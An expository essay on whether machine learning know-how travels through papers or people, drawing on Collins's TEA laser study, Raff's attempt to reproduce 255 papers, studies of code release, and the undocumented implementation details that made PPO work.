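# Does machine learning know-how travel through papers or through people?

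## What a paper leaves out, and the other ways know-how travels

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its researchers report new methods mostly in papers, which are usually free to read online. A typical paper describes an idea, gives the equations or a sketch of the procedure, and lists the system's scores on standard tests. Another team can read the paper the day it appears but may not be able to build the system. Many who try get worse scores than the published ones, or nothing that works, and companies pay heavily to hire people who have already built such a system.

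The readers lack know-how, which is everything a team must know to make a method work beyond the idea itself. Since the early 1970s, sociologists have studied how it moves between laboratories, mostly in physics, and writers on machine learning have borrowed their vocabulary.

### Some machine learning terms

A model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its answers are, slightly adjusts each weight to reduce the error, and repeats this for anything from minutes on one machine to months on thousands of chips. Before the run, people have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that the run does not change, such as the size of each adjustment or the number of examples per step. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random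 number generator, and it usually determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. The same code can produce a model with a noticeably different score if the seed changes.

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a score (the reward), and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. The model has no worked answers to imitate. Language models first learn to predict what comes next in a large training run on text, called pre-training. Post-training then shapes their behaviour and skills, often by reinforcement learning.

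To reproduce a paper's reported result is to obtain it again, within a stated tolerance. The reproduction is a reimplementation if the team writes new code from the paper's description.

### Unstated, withheld and tacit

An unstated detail is something the authors could have written down but left out, because they lacked space or assumed readers knew it. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to recover such details from related papers. They say details go unstated because researchers write for their peers, and few write for someone who wants to rebuild the system. One of their examples is the standard way of preparing data before training. Everyone in a subfield may scale and clean a dataset the same way, so nobody mentions it, and a newcomer who does it differently gets a different score.

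A withheld detail is one the authors keep secret on purpose. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the make-up of the training data and the training method, citing competition and safety.

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that its holder cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who said that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his opening example, that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how. Polanyi also had a political purpose. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes him as alarmed by proposals that the state should plan research, and as believing that tacit knowledge was too personal for any state to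 possess.

In machine learning, the closest equivalent to Polanyi's example of recognizing a face is probably reading a training log, the running record of a model's error. An experienced researcher can look at the first hours of a log and judge that the code has a mistake in it, even though the program has reported no fault. Li and colleagues class this judgment as tacit, but they also class training schedules as tacit, and a training schedule is a few numbers that anyone can write down once they have found them. By the stricter definition, it is an unstated detail. The looser usage is common, and it makes know-how sound more mysterious than it may be. A longer appendix would supply an unstated detail. A withheld detail spreads only if someone who knows it talks or changes employer, or if someone else rediscovers it. Tacit knowledge takes practice, preferably beside someone who already has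 it.

### The TEA laser

The British sociologist Harry Collins studied this question in laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) follows physicists who were all trying to build a transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a gas laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, the electrical discharge that powers a gas laser tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, solved the problem early in 1968, and the device stayed secret for two years. Its members then published papers, spoke at conferences and received visitors from all over the world.

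The laser suited such a study. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Success was easy to recognise, since a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each one for the names of others. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a search of citations turned up no more. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of five laboratories in North America.

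Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The articles mainly told people what others had achieved. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, someone went to work at the source laboratory for a time, for instance as a visiting fellow or a student. Most transfers were between people who already knew each other. One link in North America existed because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory.

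The story includes all three sorts of missing detail. Scientists withheld some details deliberately. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so they appeared open while holding back what the visitor didn't know to ask about.

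Other gaps were unintentional. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, and copied it. One sentence in an article would have been enough, but its author would first have had to realise that the lead's length mattered.

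The missing know-how could also be knowing which details did not matter. One British laboratory received the electrode shape as a set of equations, got the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed the shape roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those groups' lasers worked. Collins estimated that the first laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbour.

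The rest of the know-how seems truly tacit. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. One group built an exact copy of a working laser, as far as they could tell, but couldn't get it to run and gave up.

Collins acknowledged that it was less certain how far this carries over to other fields. He thought his case was unusually favourable to his thesis because the field was new and the work was done by hand. He also did not claim that building from the literature was impossible, since a laboratory might always reinvent the device. And the literature was improving. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and even manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university had begun to build from it, though only after telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins did not yet know whether that attempt would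 succeed.

A visit can also give researchers confidence that a result is real. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a Moscow group that had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck. The group put the quality factor (Q) of the ringing at 400 million. Nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million, and some doubted the Russians. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Moscow team then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but they convinced the Glasgow group that the result was real, and the group kept trying through months of failure. In June 1999, with the same Russian back in their laboratory, they measured more than 100 million. Another physicist, describing a laser that took enormous patience to start, told Collins, "Once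 you know it will go you can do it." A paper can also let readers know that something can be done, without giving any of the details, provided they believe it.

### Can a skill be forgotten?

If some know-how lives only in people, it can be lost when they die. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this idea to nuclear weapons, which most people assume can't be uninvented. They accepted that the physics would survive in textbooks, but argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent part of it.

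Their evidence appears most fully in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the argument as a chapter. The chapter starts with Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. By 1943 the idea of the bomb was essentially complete on paper, and the first plan for the laboratory provided for about forty people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of around 3,000, mostly because of practical problems such as casting explosives without bubbles. The chapter also draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. These staff had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict an explosion, but still said that a new designer needed five years to become useful. One of them had tried to write a secret textbook of the craft and failed.

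Other countries' attempts to copy the American atomic bomb come closest to testing what documents can do. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Even with Stalin's full backing, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain had documents as well as more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and its copy took five years.

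MacKenzie grants that none of these durations cleanly measures tacit knowledge. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The designers had a motive to stress their own judgment, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb took less time than it did. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the case, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

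A weaker claim, close to the one Dennis makes, survives these objections. A programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but the lack probably will not stop it. The handicap also shrinks with time. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once required a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

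### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins's 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from stating it. Philosophia Scientiæ's call for papers about the book, also titled *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, describes relational tacit knowledge as knowledge that people could make explicit but have not, because of their relations with one another. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in a person's body and brain, like riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals pick it up by living in that community, the way they learn to use a language properly.

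The relational kind therefore covers both unstated and withheld details. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that Collins counts even secrets as relational and finds this kind less interesting in theory than the collective kind. To someone trying to rebuild a language model, the relational kind may well matter more, since a single number that a rival keeps secret can take months to work out.

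The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, uses laboratory craft that spreads only when people move as an example of the collective kind, which sounds like the laser. Yet the length of the capacitor lead is relational by definition, because Collins could state it to an interviewer in a sentence. Knowledge can apparently change category once somebody notices it.

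### Five channels

A channel is a route by which know-how reaches a new team. Papers are the easiest channel to use. A team can learn from a paper what the idea is and that it works, but not whatever the authors left out.

Authors may also release their code, data and trained weights. Machine learning differs a good deal from laser building here, because working code has to contain every setting it uses, including those whose importance the authors never noticed. A team that copies the code gets the equivalent of the short lead without knowing that it matters. The code lacks the reason for each choice and the record of what failed. With the weights, a team can run a model, and even train it further, without knowing how to make one.

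People can bring all three sorts of know-how by moving or just by visiting, but each person knows only a part. MacKenzie reports that the British who had worked at Los Alamos could list the bomb's components and state its principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium.

Know-how can also travel through a model's outputs, a route that the older cases lacked. Watching a laser beam teaches someone very little about building lasers, but a team can question a rival's model and train its own on the answers. This method, called distillation, can pass on an ability that neither team could describe in words.

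The last channel is a team's own experiments. Any team that can afford the failures can learn this way, even when it has no access to the other channels. The Soviet bomb designers relied heavily on their own experiments even though they had Fuchs's description.

The cases ahead range from one researcher's attempts to reproduce 255 papers to AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves, writing code, running it and reading the results. The same questions apply to each. Which channels were open to the newcomers? Did they rebuild the whole system, match one score, or make something that only resembled the original? How long did it take? Where two developers compete, how long after a capability first appeared at one did it appear at the other? How much money and computing did the work take, and how many people?

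Other factors could also explain the outcome. A team may succeed because it has more computing power, because its members learned the relevant skills on an earlier project, or because it was about to find the method anyway. In the laser study, two laboratories, one British and one French, were no more than six months behind Origin with the more advanced design. An observer who looked only at the dates could easily have attributed their success to Origin's publications.

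## One researcher's attempt to reproduce 255 papers without the authors' code

Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, spent much of the 2010s implementing methods from other people's papers for JSAT, his machine learning software library. He found that implementing a method was the best way to understand it. He kept notes on every paper because, on an earlier project, he had struggled to find his sources again when fixing bugs. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff 2019), he used those notes to study what makes a paper reproducible without the authors' code.

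The study covers 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Each proposed at least one new method, and Raff first tried to implement all of them between 2012 and 2017. He left out papers if he had looked at the authors' code before succeeding, or if friends, co-workers or advisers had written them. So he worked from the papers, his own experiments, emails to authors he did not know and, for some well-known methods, lecture notes.

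He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, though his results didn't have to match each claim exactly. For example, he accepted a 300-fold speedup over an older method where the paper had reported a 700-fold one. Where a paper ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. By these rules he reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%.

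### Which papers he could reproduce

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which of them went with success. These are some of his counts:

| Feature of the paper | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Raff read it once before he had a full implementation | 45 | 45 (100%) |
| Two or three readings | 78 | 70 (90%) |
| Four or five readings | 57 | 33 (58%) |
| Six or more readings | 75 | 14 (19%) |
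| Hyperparameters given | 192 | 138 (72%) |
| Hyperparameters not given | 55 | 21 (38%) |
| Mainly experimental | 80 | 66 (83%) |
| Mainly theoretical | 84 | 31 (37%) |
| Authors' code public | 136 | 92 (68%) |
| Authors' code not public | 119 | 70 (59%) |

Raff measured readability by the number of times he read a paper, and this had the strongest relationship with success. The relationship is partly circular, though, since anyone whose program doesn't work will probably reread the paper. The row on hyperparameters is easier to interpret. These settings are typical of the details that papers leave out, and Raff failed to reproduce most of the papers that omitted them.

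Pseudo-code, an outline of a program in something close to plain English, had a less obvious effect. Raff reproduced 73% of the papers that had none, but only 40% of those whose pseudo-code was a terse list of steps that referred to other sections. Papers with fewer equations per page were also more likely to be reproduced, as were papers with more tables. The year of publication, the venue, and the presence of an appendix or a simplified example problem made no detectable difference.

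Raff had not looked at the authors' code, so the last two rows show only whether people who release code also write more complete papers. If they do, the effect is small enough to be due to chance.

### The emails

Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and one of the 24 whose authors did not (4%).

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a rise from 63.5% to 84% after Raff contacted the authors. But the 63.5% covers all 255 papers, including these 50, and he reproduced only 23 of the 50. That leaves 205 papers whose authors he did not contact, and he reproduced 139 of them (68%).

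The information in the authors' replies may not explain Raff's success in reproducing their papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, suggest that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. Raff adds that a reply may have encouraged him to keep going. He also counted any reply to any email and did not report what the replies contained.

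Raff's 68% success rate on the papers he never asked about helps a little here. He says he often wrote to ask about gaps in a paper, so the 50 papers he asked about were probably harder to reproduce than the rest. If responsive authors simply wrote better papers, he should have had less reason to write to them. Yet he reproduced their papers more often than the ones he never asked about, which is hard to explain by good writing alone.

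A more serious rival explanation is that authors are less likely to reply when their work is unsound or abandoned, because they may have lost their code or be unable to get their own method to work any more. Both this and the authors' help probably account for some of the gap, but Raff's data can't show how much each contributes. To find out, someone would have to collect authors' answers and pass on only a random half of them.

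Pineau and colleagues also note that large replication projects in other disciplines saw no similar gain from involving the original authors. They leave open whether machine learning has the same problem as those fields or mainly a reporting problem.

If the replies did help, they must have supplied details the papers left out, not tacit knowledge, because they were emails between strangers. Raff did not need to watch anyone work, whereas some of the laser builders apparently did.

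### How long it took

Raff came to think it was wrong to treat reproducibility as a yes-or-no question, because a reader who has failed to reproduce a paper so far may only need more time. For *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff 2020), he calculated how long 90 of his 162 successful reproductions had taken, using start dates from his reference manager and end dates from JSAT's public change history. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8. The longest effort in the original study took four and a half years. These are calendar days, including breaks for other papers and the rest of his life, and he had no record of the hours he worked.

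He analysed the times with a method from medicine that estimates how likely an event is at each moment, given that it has not happened yet. The event here is a successful reproduction, and a failed paper counts as one that is still waiting. In the simpler of his two models, the rate of success at time *t* for a paper with features *x* is

λ(*t* | *x*) = λ₀(*t*) · exp(β · *x*)

where λ₀ is a baseline rate and the coefficients β set how much each feature multiplies it. The top grade of readability multiplied the rate by about 4.5, and the lowest cut it to about a quarter. Raff had no times for the failures, so he assigned each one the mean of 218.8 days. Using the median instead led to much the same conclusions.

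According to the second, more flexible model, Raff finished sooner when the authors had released their code, even though he had not looked at it. He suspects that he tried harder when he was more confident that a result was real. If so, the same effect kept the Glasgow physicists working on their sapphire. Neither model included author replies as a feature, so the follow-up doesn't help answer the question about the emails.

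### Missing know-how or wrong results?

Some of the 93 attempts may have failed because the published result was wrong, rather than because the paper left out know-how. Raff did not record why each attempt failed. From memory, he lists unclear notation, missing steps, derivatives that he had to work out himself, and "minor" settings that turned out to matter a lot. He rarely suspected that a result was false. But this is one person's recollection, and it is hard to tell a false result from a missing detail when the program doesn't work.

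A successful reproduction also doesn't show that a method is good. Raff cites a 2019 study by Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, who tried to reproduce 18 papers on recommendation systems. They reproduced 7 with reasonable effort, but properly tuned older methods did better than 6 of those 7.

The outcome also depended on the reader. Raff reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning, but none of the 6 on Bayesian methods and none of the 4 on fairness. He attributes these failures to his own background and does not believe that either field is irreproducible. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an account of the study in the magazine The Gradient, he calls his success rate a lower bound, because specialists might succeed where he failed.

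Gundersen and colleagues think the rate is probably too high. They argue that Raff's papers came from a fairly narrow range and that each method he implemented may have made the next one easier. Raff found no link between the year he first tried a paper and his success, which is evidence against a practice effect. However, he started with well-known methods that others had already implemented many times, so his later papers may have been harder, which could have hidden any improvement.

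The study's biggest limit, for the cases still to come, is the small scale of most of the computing involved. Of the 255 papers, 213 needed only a desktop computer. Ten needed a cluster, a group of linked machines that share one job, and Raff reproduced none of them, although he had access to one. He suspected that authors had left out details of how they organised their clusters, but could not confirm it. Ten papers are a small sample, but the failures are relevant because developers train large language models on clusters.

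### Checklists and code release

In 2018 Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo, in Norway, checked 400 papers from two AI conferences for information that someone reproducing the work would want, such as the data, the code and the experimental setup. They put reproducibility at 26% without trying to reproduce any of the papers. Raff objected that they had assumed which information mattered.

NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, started a reproducibility programme in 2019. It required authors to fill in a checklist about their methods and experiments, said it expected code with accepted papers that presented a new algorithm, and let volunteers sign up to reproduce papers. Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted papers with a link to code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, although providing code was optional. Volunteers took on 173 papers, many of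 them as coursework. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that any of this improved the papers.

Code release kept growing, but the checklists may not be the reason. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five conferences. The share of experimental papers that mention public code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The researchers compared the trend in seven kinds of information before and after each conference brought in a checklist or guideline. The improvement sped up afterwards in only 15 of 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

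A paper that links to a repository may still not provide code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, downloaded the linked repositories and used a language model to check their contents. Of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, 2,608 (49%) had code for training or testing the model, and 882 (17%) had trained weights. Some repositories contained only a short note, and many links did not work.

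The researchers report a marked fall in code sharing in 2025 at all five conferences they cover, but their tables are more mixed. The share of papers with any code fell by less than two percentage points at NeurIPS and rose slightly at ICML. The share with training code fell at all five, including from 47% to 36% at NeurIPS. The drop in training code matters more for know-how, because training code shows how to make a model, while testing code shows how to run a finished one. Some of the missing code may be late, since authors often promise code before they post it and NeurIPS 2025 was recent when the researchers gathered at least some of their data.

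Released code seems to help a paper spread. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code get about twice as many citations on average, but better or more popular papers may also be more likely to come with code. Kang (2024), in *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, addressed part of this problem by matching papers that had repositories with papers on similar topics that didn't, and comparing their citations after the first repository appeared. The papers with repositories received about 20% more citations a month, though a citation doesn't prove that anyone got the method to work.

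### Does the released code work?

Gundersen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of papers with and without code. They took 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped 8 that needed data or equipment they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. They chose not to contact the authors. They reproduced, at least in part, 6 of the 7 papers that had both code and data, and 5 of the 15 that had only data.

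The sample is tiny, and a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in sixteen. "In part" could also mean that only one experiment matched. Still, Raff, who didn't read the authors' code, succeeded only slightly more often with papers whose authors had shared it. So the advantage in Gundersen's sample probably came from using the code, rather than from authors who share code being more careful and writing papers that are easier to rebuild.

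Poor documentation and missing code were not associated with failure, because the team could read what was there and write the rest. But the reproduction failed in all five cases where the dataset online did not match the one in the paper.

Running released code reproduces results much less often. Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which researchers ran the authors' code and repeated the results of 25%, 26% and 32% of the papers they chose. Those rates are now old. Coakley and colleagues estimate that 64% of 2024's experimental papers are reproducible, by applying the 86% and 33% success rates from Gundersen's 22 attempts to the whole field, but they describe the estimate as highly uncertain.

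More recent work shows how released code goes wrong. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 problems that users reported on GitHub, the website where most researchers post their code, for 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. They included only papers with at least one report, so their data can't show what share of repositories work. A repository without reports may work, or perhaps nobody has tried it.

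More than half of the reports concerned what the researchers call a silent wrong setup, in which a program runs to the end with the wrong configuration and gives no warning. *ReproBridge* (2026) lists similar work that newcomers must do even when the code is public, including finding the intended configuration, repairing the data-loading code, and working out how the program's output became the score in the paper.

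A careful reader can spot many of these faults. Li and colleagues gave AI agents each paper and its code but did not let them run anything. For about 90% of the ICLR 2026 papers, the best agent listed at least one problem related to one a user had reported, and for about 60% it identified a reported problem exactly.

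## The unpublished details that made the PPO algorithm work

Raff worked from papers alone, but researchers who studied Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from OpenAI, had both the paper and the code and could compare them line by line. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented PPO as a change of a few lines to an existing program. PPO became one of the most popular algorithms of its type (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024), and developers later used it to post-train language models. But many versions that other people wrote and posted online scored worse than OpenAI's.

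### How PPO works

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that chooses the actions. Given a situation *s*, it assigns a probability to each possible action *a*. The simplest training method collects data by letting the policy act for a while, updates the policy once, and throws the data away. Updating the policy several times from the same data would require less data overall, but the policy can then change so much that its performance collapses. PPO is meant to allow several updates while keeping the policy close to the version that collected the data.

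To measure how far the policy has moved, PPO uses the probability ratio:

*r* = π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_old(*a* | *s*)

If the old policy took an action with probability 20% and the updated one would take it with probability 26%, the ratio is 1.3.

PPO also needs the advantage, *A*, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual choice in that situation. To estimate it, the program trains a value network, which predicts the total reward still to come, *V*(*s*). After each step it calculates

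δ = reward + γ · *V*(next situation) − *V*(current situation)

where γ, usually 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the value network predicted 10 points, the action earned 1, and the network now predicts 11 more. Ignoring γ, the action did 2 points better than expected. The advantage is the sum of these differences over the following steps, with smaller and smaller weights.

Training then maximises the average, over all the data, of

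min( *r* · *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A* )

The clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. For a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of 2, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6, the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the minimum is 2.4. If another update raised the ratio to 1.5, the minimum would still be 2.4, so making the action even more probable would not increase the objective.

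Now suppose the action was bad, with an advantage of −2, and an update has accidentally made it more probable. The two terms are −2.6 and −2.4, and the minimum is −2.6, the unclipped term. Clipping therefore has no effect, and training can still improve the result by making the action less probable again.

Schulman's earlier method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), explicitly limits how far the new policy can move from the old one, which takes more computation. PPO was meant to be as stable as TRPO but simpler. Schulman and colleagues tried several versions of the objective on seven simulated robots, scaling the scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the same objective without clipping scored −0.39. They reported that PPO did better than TRPO and other methods on almost all of these tasks. A reader would naturally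 conclude that clipping explained PPO's better results.

### What else was in the code

OpenAI posted code for PPO on the day the paper came out, and kept revising it until January 2020. The revised code does several things that play no part in the paper's argument:

- **Value clipping.** The paper trains the value network on its squared error. The code also calculates the error for a prediction held within ε of the old one, and uses the larger of the two.
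- **Reward scaling.** The code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running total of past rewards, so that the numbers stay in a similar range from task to task.
- **Advantage normalisation.** In each small batch of data, the code subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation.
- **Learning-rate decay.** The code shrinks the size of the weight adjustments steadily to zero over the run. The paper mentions this only in a table of settings for Atari video games. Its table for the simulated robots gives a single number, 0.0003.
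- **Initialisation.** The code chooses the starting weights by a particular scheme and makes those in the policy's last layer very small, so an untrained policy does nearly the same thing in every situation.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such details matter. The researchers found nine in OpenAI's code, not counting advantage normalisation, and had enough computing power to test four thoroughly: value clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay. They trained PPO on a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated humanoid, using all 16 combinations of the four details switched on or off. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rate and used five random seeds. Reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay each made a large difference, and the highest scores needed all three.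 Value clipping did not clearly help.

They then gave similar details to TRPO and took them away from PPO. Each score below is an average over at least 80 training runs:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
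| PPO with details but no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

On the walker and one-legged hopper tasks, the details mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. PPO without them scored about the same as plain TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details, rather than clipping, explained most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

The humanoid results fit that conclusion less well. With the details, TRPO beat PPO by 224 points, while adding the details raised PPO's score by only 132. The comparison also wasn't quite even, because the researchers copied PPO's details from OpenAI's code, but for TRPO they searched for the best combination and added a new detail of their own. I therefore don't read the table as evidence that TRPO is the better algorithm.

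The last row looks hard to reconcile with the −0.39 in the original paper. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. Schulman and colleagues removed clipping and left the learning rate at 0.0003. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new rates and ended up with ones five to eight times smaller than those they used for PPO with clipping. Small steps, like clipping, keep a policy close to its predecessor. The tasks also differed. The original average was negative because of a single task, a running half-cheetah, that Engstrom and colleagues did not use.

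They also found that clipping does not reliably keep the ratio in its range. Each round of updates starts with the new policy identical to the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. If that step is large, it can take the ratio of a good action past 1.2. The clipped term then stops pushing the ratio up but doesn't pull it back down. In their runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit.

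### A quarter of a million training runs

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues ran a much larger test at Google. They wrote one program that let them adjust more than 50 such choices, and checked that it roughly matched the PPO paper's scores with the settings from OpenAI's code. Then they trained more than 250,000 policies on five simulated robots.

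The researchers sorted the choices into eight groups and varied the settings in one group at a time at random, keeping the rest at values known to work. They had to vary settings together because the best learning rate, for example, depends on the batch size, but almost any random combination of all the settings includes at least one bad enough to prevent learning. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, which is roughly what someone could expect after trying 20 random combinations and keeping the best.

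Their results for the five details are similar to Engstrom's where the two studies overlap, but more specific:

| Detail | Test of 16 combinations | Sweep of over 50 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | No clear benefit | Lowered scores |
| Reward scaling | Large benefit | Tested a related method, with mixed results |
| Advantage normalisation | Not tested | Little effect |
| Learning-rate decay | Large benefit | Small benefit, except 15% on one task |
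| Initialisation | Large benefit | Large benefit, from the policy's last layer |

The sweep was most informative about initialisation. The code combines a mathematical scheme for choosing the weights with a scale for each layer, and Engstrom and colleagues had switched both on or off together. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied them separately. They found that most schemes worked about equally well, but that just making the weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller raised the humanoid's score by 66%. They also remarked that papers rarely mention how researchers initialised the policy.

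In the sweep, PPO's clipped objective beat the alternatives on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The two objectives that put no limit on the policy's change did worse on every task. TRPO was not among the alternatives. Together, the two studies suggest that a policy needs some limit on how fast it changes, but that clipping is only one way to provide it.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that rescaling the value network's targets was crucial for the humanoid and the half-cheetah but significantly hurt the walker, and they were not sure why it mattered so much. They tested only simulated robots, so their advice may not hold for video games or language models.

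### Luck and other people's code

Someone who gets a low score from PPO may have missed a detail, but may also have been unlucky. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO on the half-cheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages differed so much that they looked like results from different algorithms. Schulman and colleagues had used three seeds per task. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that Henderson's team and every paper they reviewed used five or fewer.

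The size of the network mattered as well. With everything else the same, PPO scored 2790 on the hopper when the policy had two layers of 64 units, but 61 when it had layers of 400 and 300 units.

Henderson and colleagues compared three versions of TRPO, though not of PPO, using the same hyperparameters. On the half-cheetah task, the original TRPO code scored 1939, a version from another group 834, and OpenAI's newer version 205. They say Schulman and colleagues compared PPO against that last version. PPO scored 2201 in the same tests, about ten times as much as OpenAI's TRPO but close enough to the original TRPO that the difference could be chance. On the hopper task, though, OpenAI's TRPO was the best of the three, so the choice of code did not always favour PPO.

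### Thirty-seven details

None of these studies gave newcomers a complete list of what to implement. Shengyi Huang and four colleagues set out to provide one in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022). They described 13 details that apply to any task, 9 for Atari games, 9 for simulated robots, 5 for policies with memory and 1 for games that need several simultaneous inputs, such as a direction and a button. They linked each detail to the line of OpenAI's code where it appears.

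Huang's team first had to decide which code to copy. OpenAI had rewritten PPO in November 2017 and revised it several times after that, and the versions performed differently. The team chose the last version, from January 2020, which scored 409 on the Atari game Breakout when they tested it. The PPO paper had reported a score of 275, and OpenAI's own test of a 2018 version gave 114.

They blame part of the difficulty on good software engineering. Programmers usually split a large program into files that they can work on separately, but this scatters an algorithm's details. For instance, the code that sets PPO's starting weights is in a folder for a different algorithm. Ben Bales, who worked at the same company as Huang, similarly argued in *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022) that sharing the code may not be enough if nobody explains the many extra details in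 words.

Some of the details are tiny. Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting the weights, includes a small constant that prevents division by zero. PPO's code sets it to 0.00001, while a popular software library defaults to 0.00000001. The paper doesn't give the number, and OpenAI's code doesn't offer it as an option, so a reader would have to notice it in the middle of a line. Other details determine whether the program works at all. In the team's informal tests, forgetting to rescale the game's pixel brightness from 0–255 to 0–1 made the policy change wildly at the first update.

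In one case the paper was a better guide than the code. The code sets the number of games run in parallel to the number of processors in the machine, which would make the result depend on the computer. The team instead used 8, the number given in the paper.

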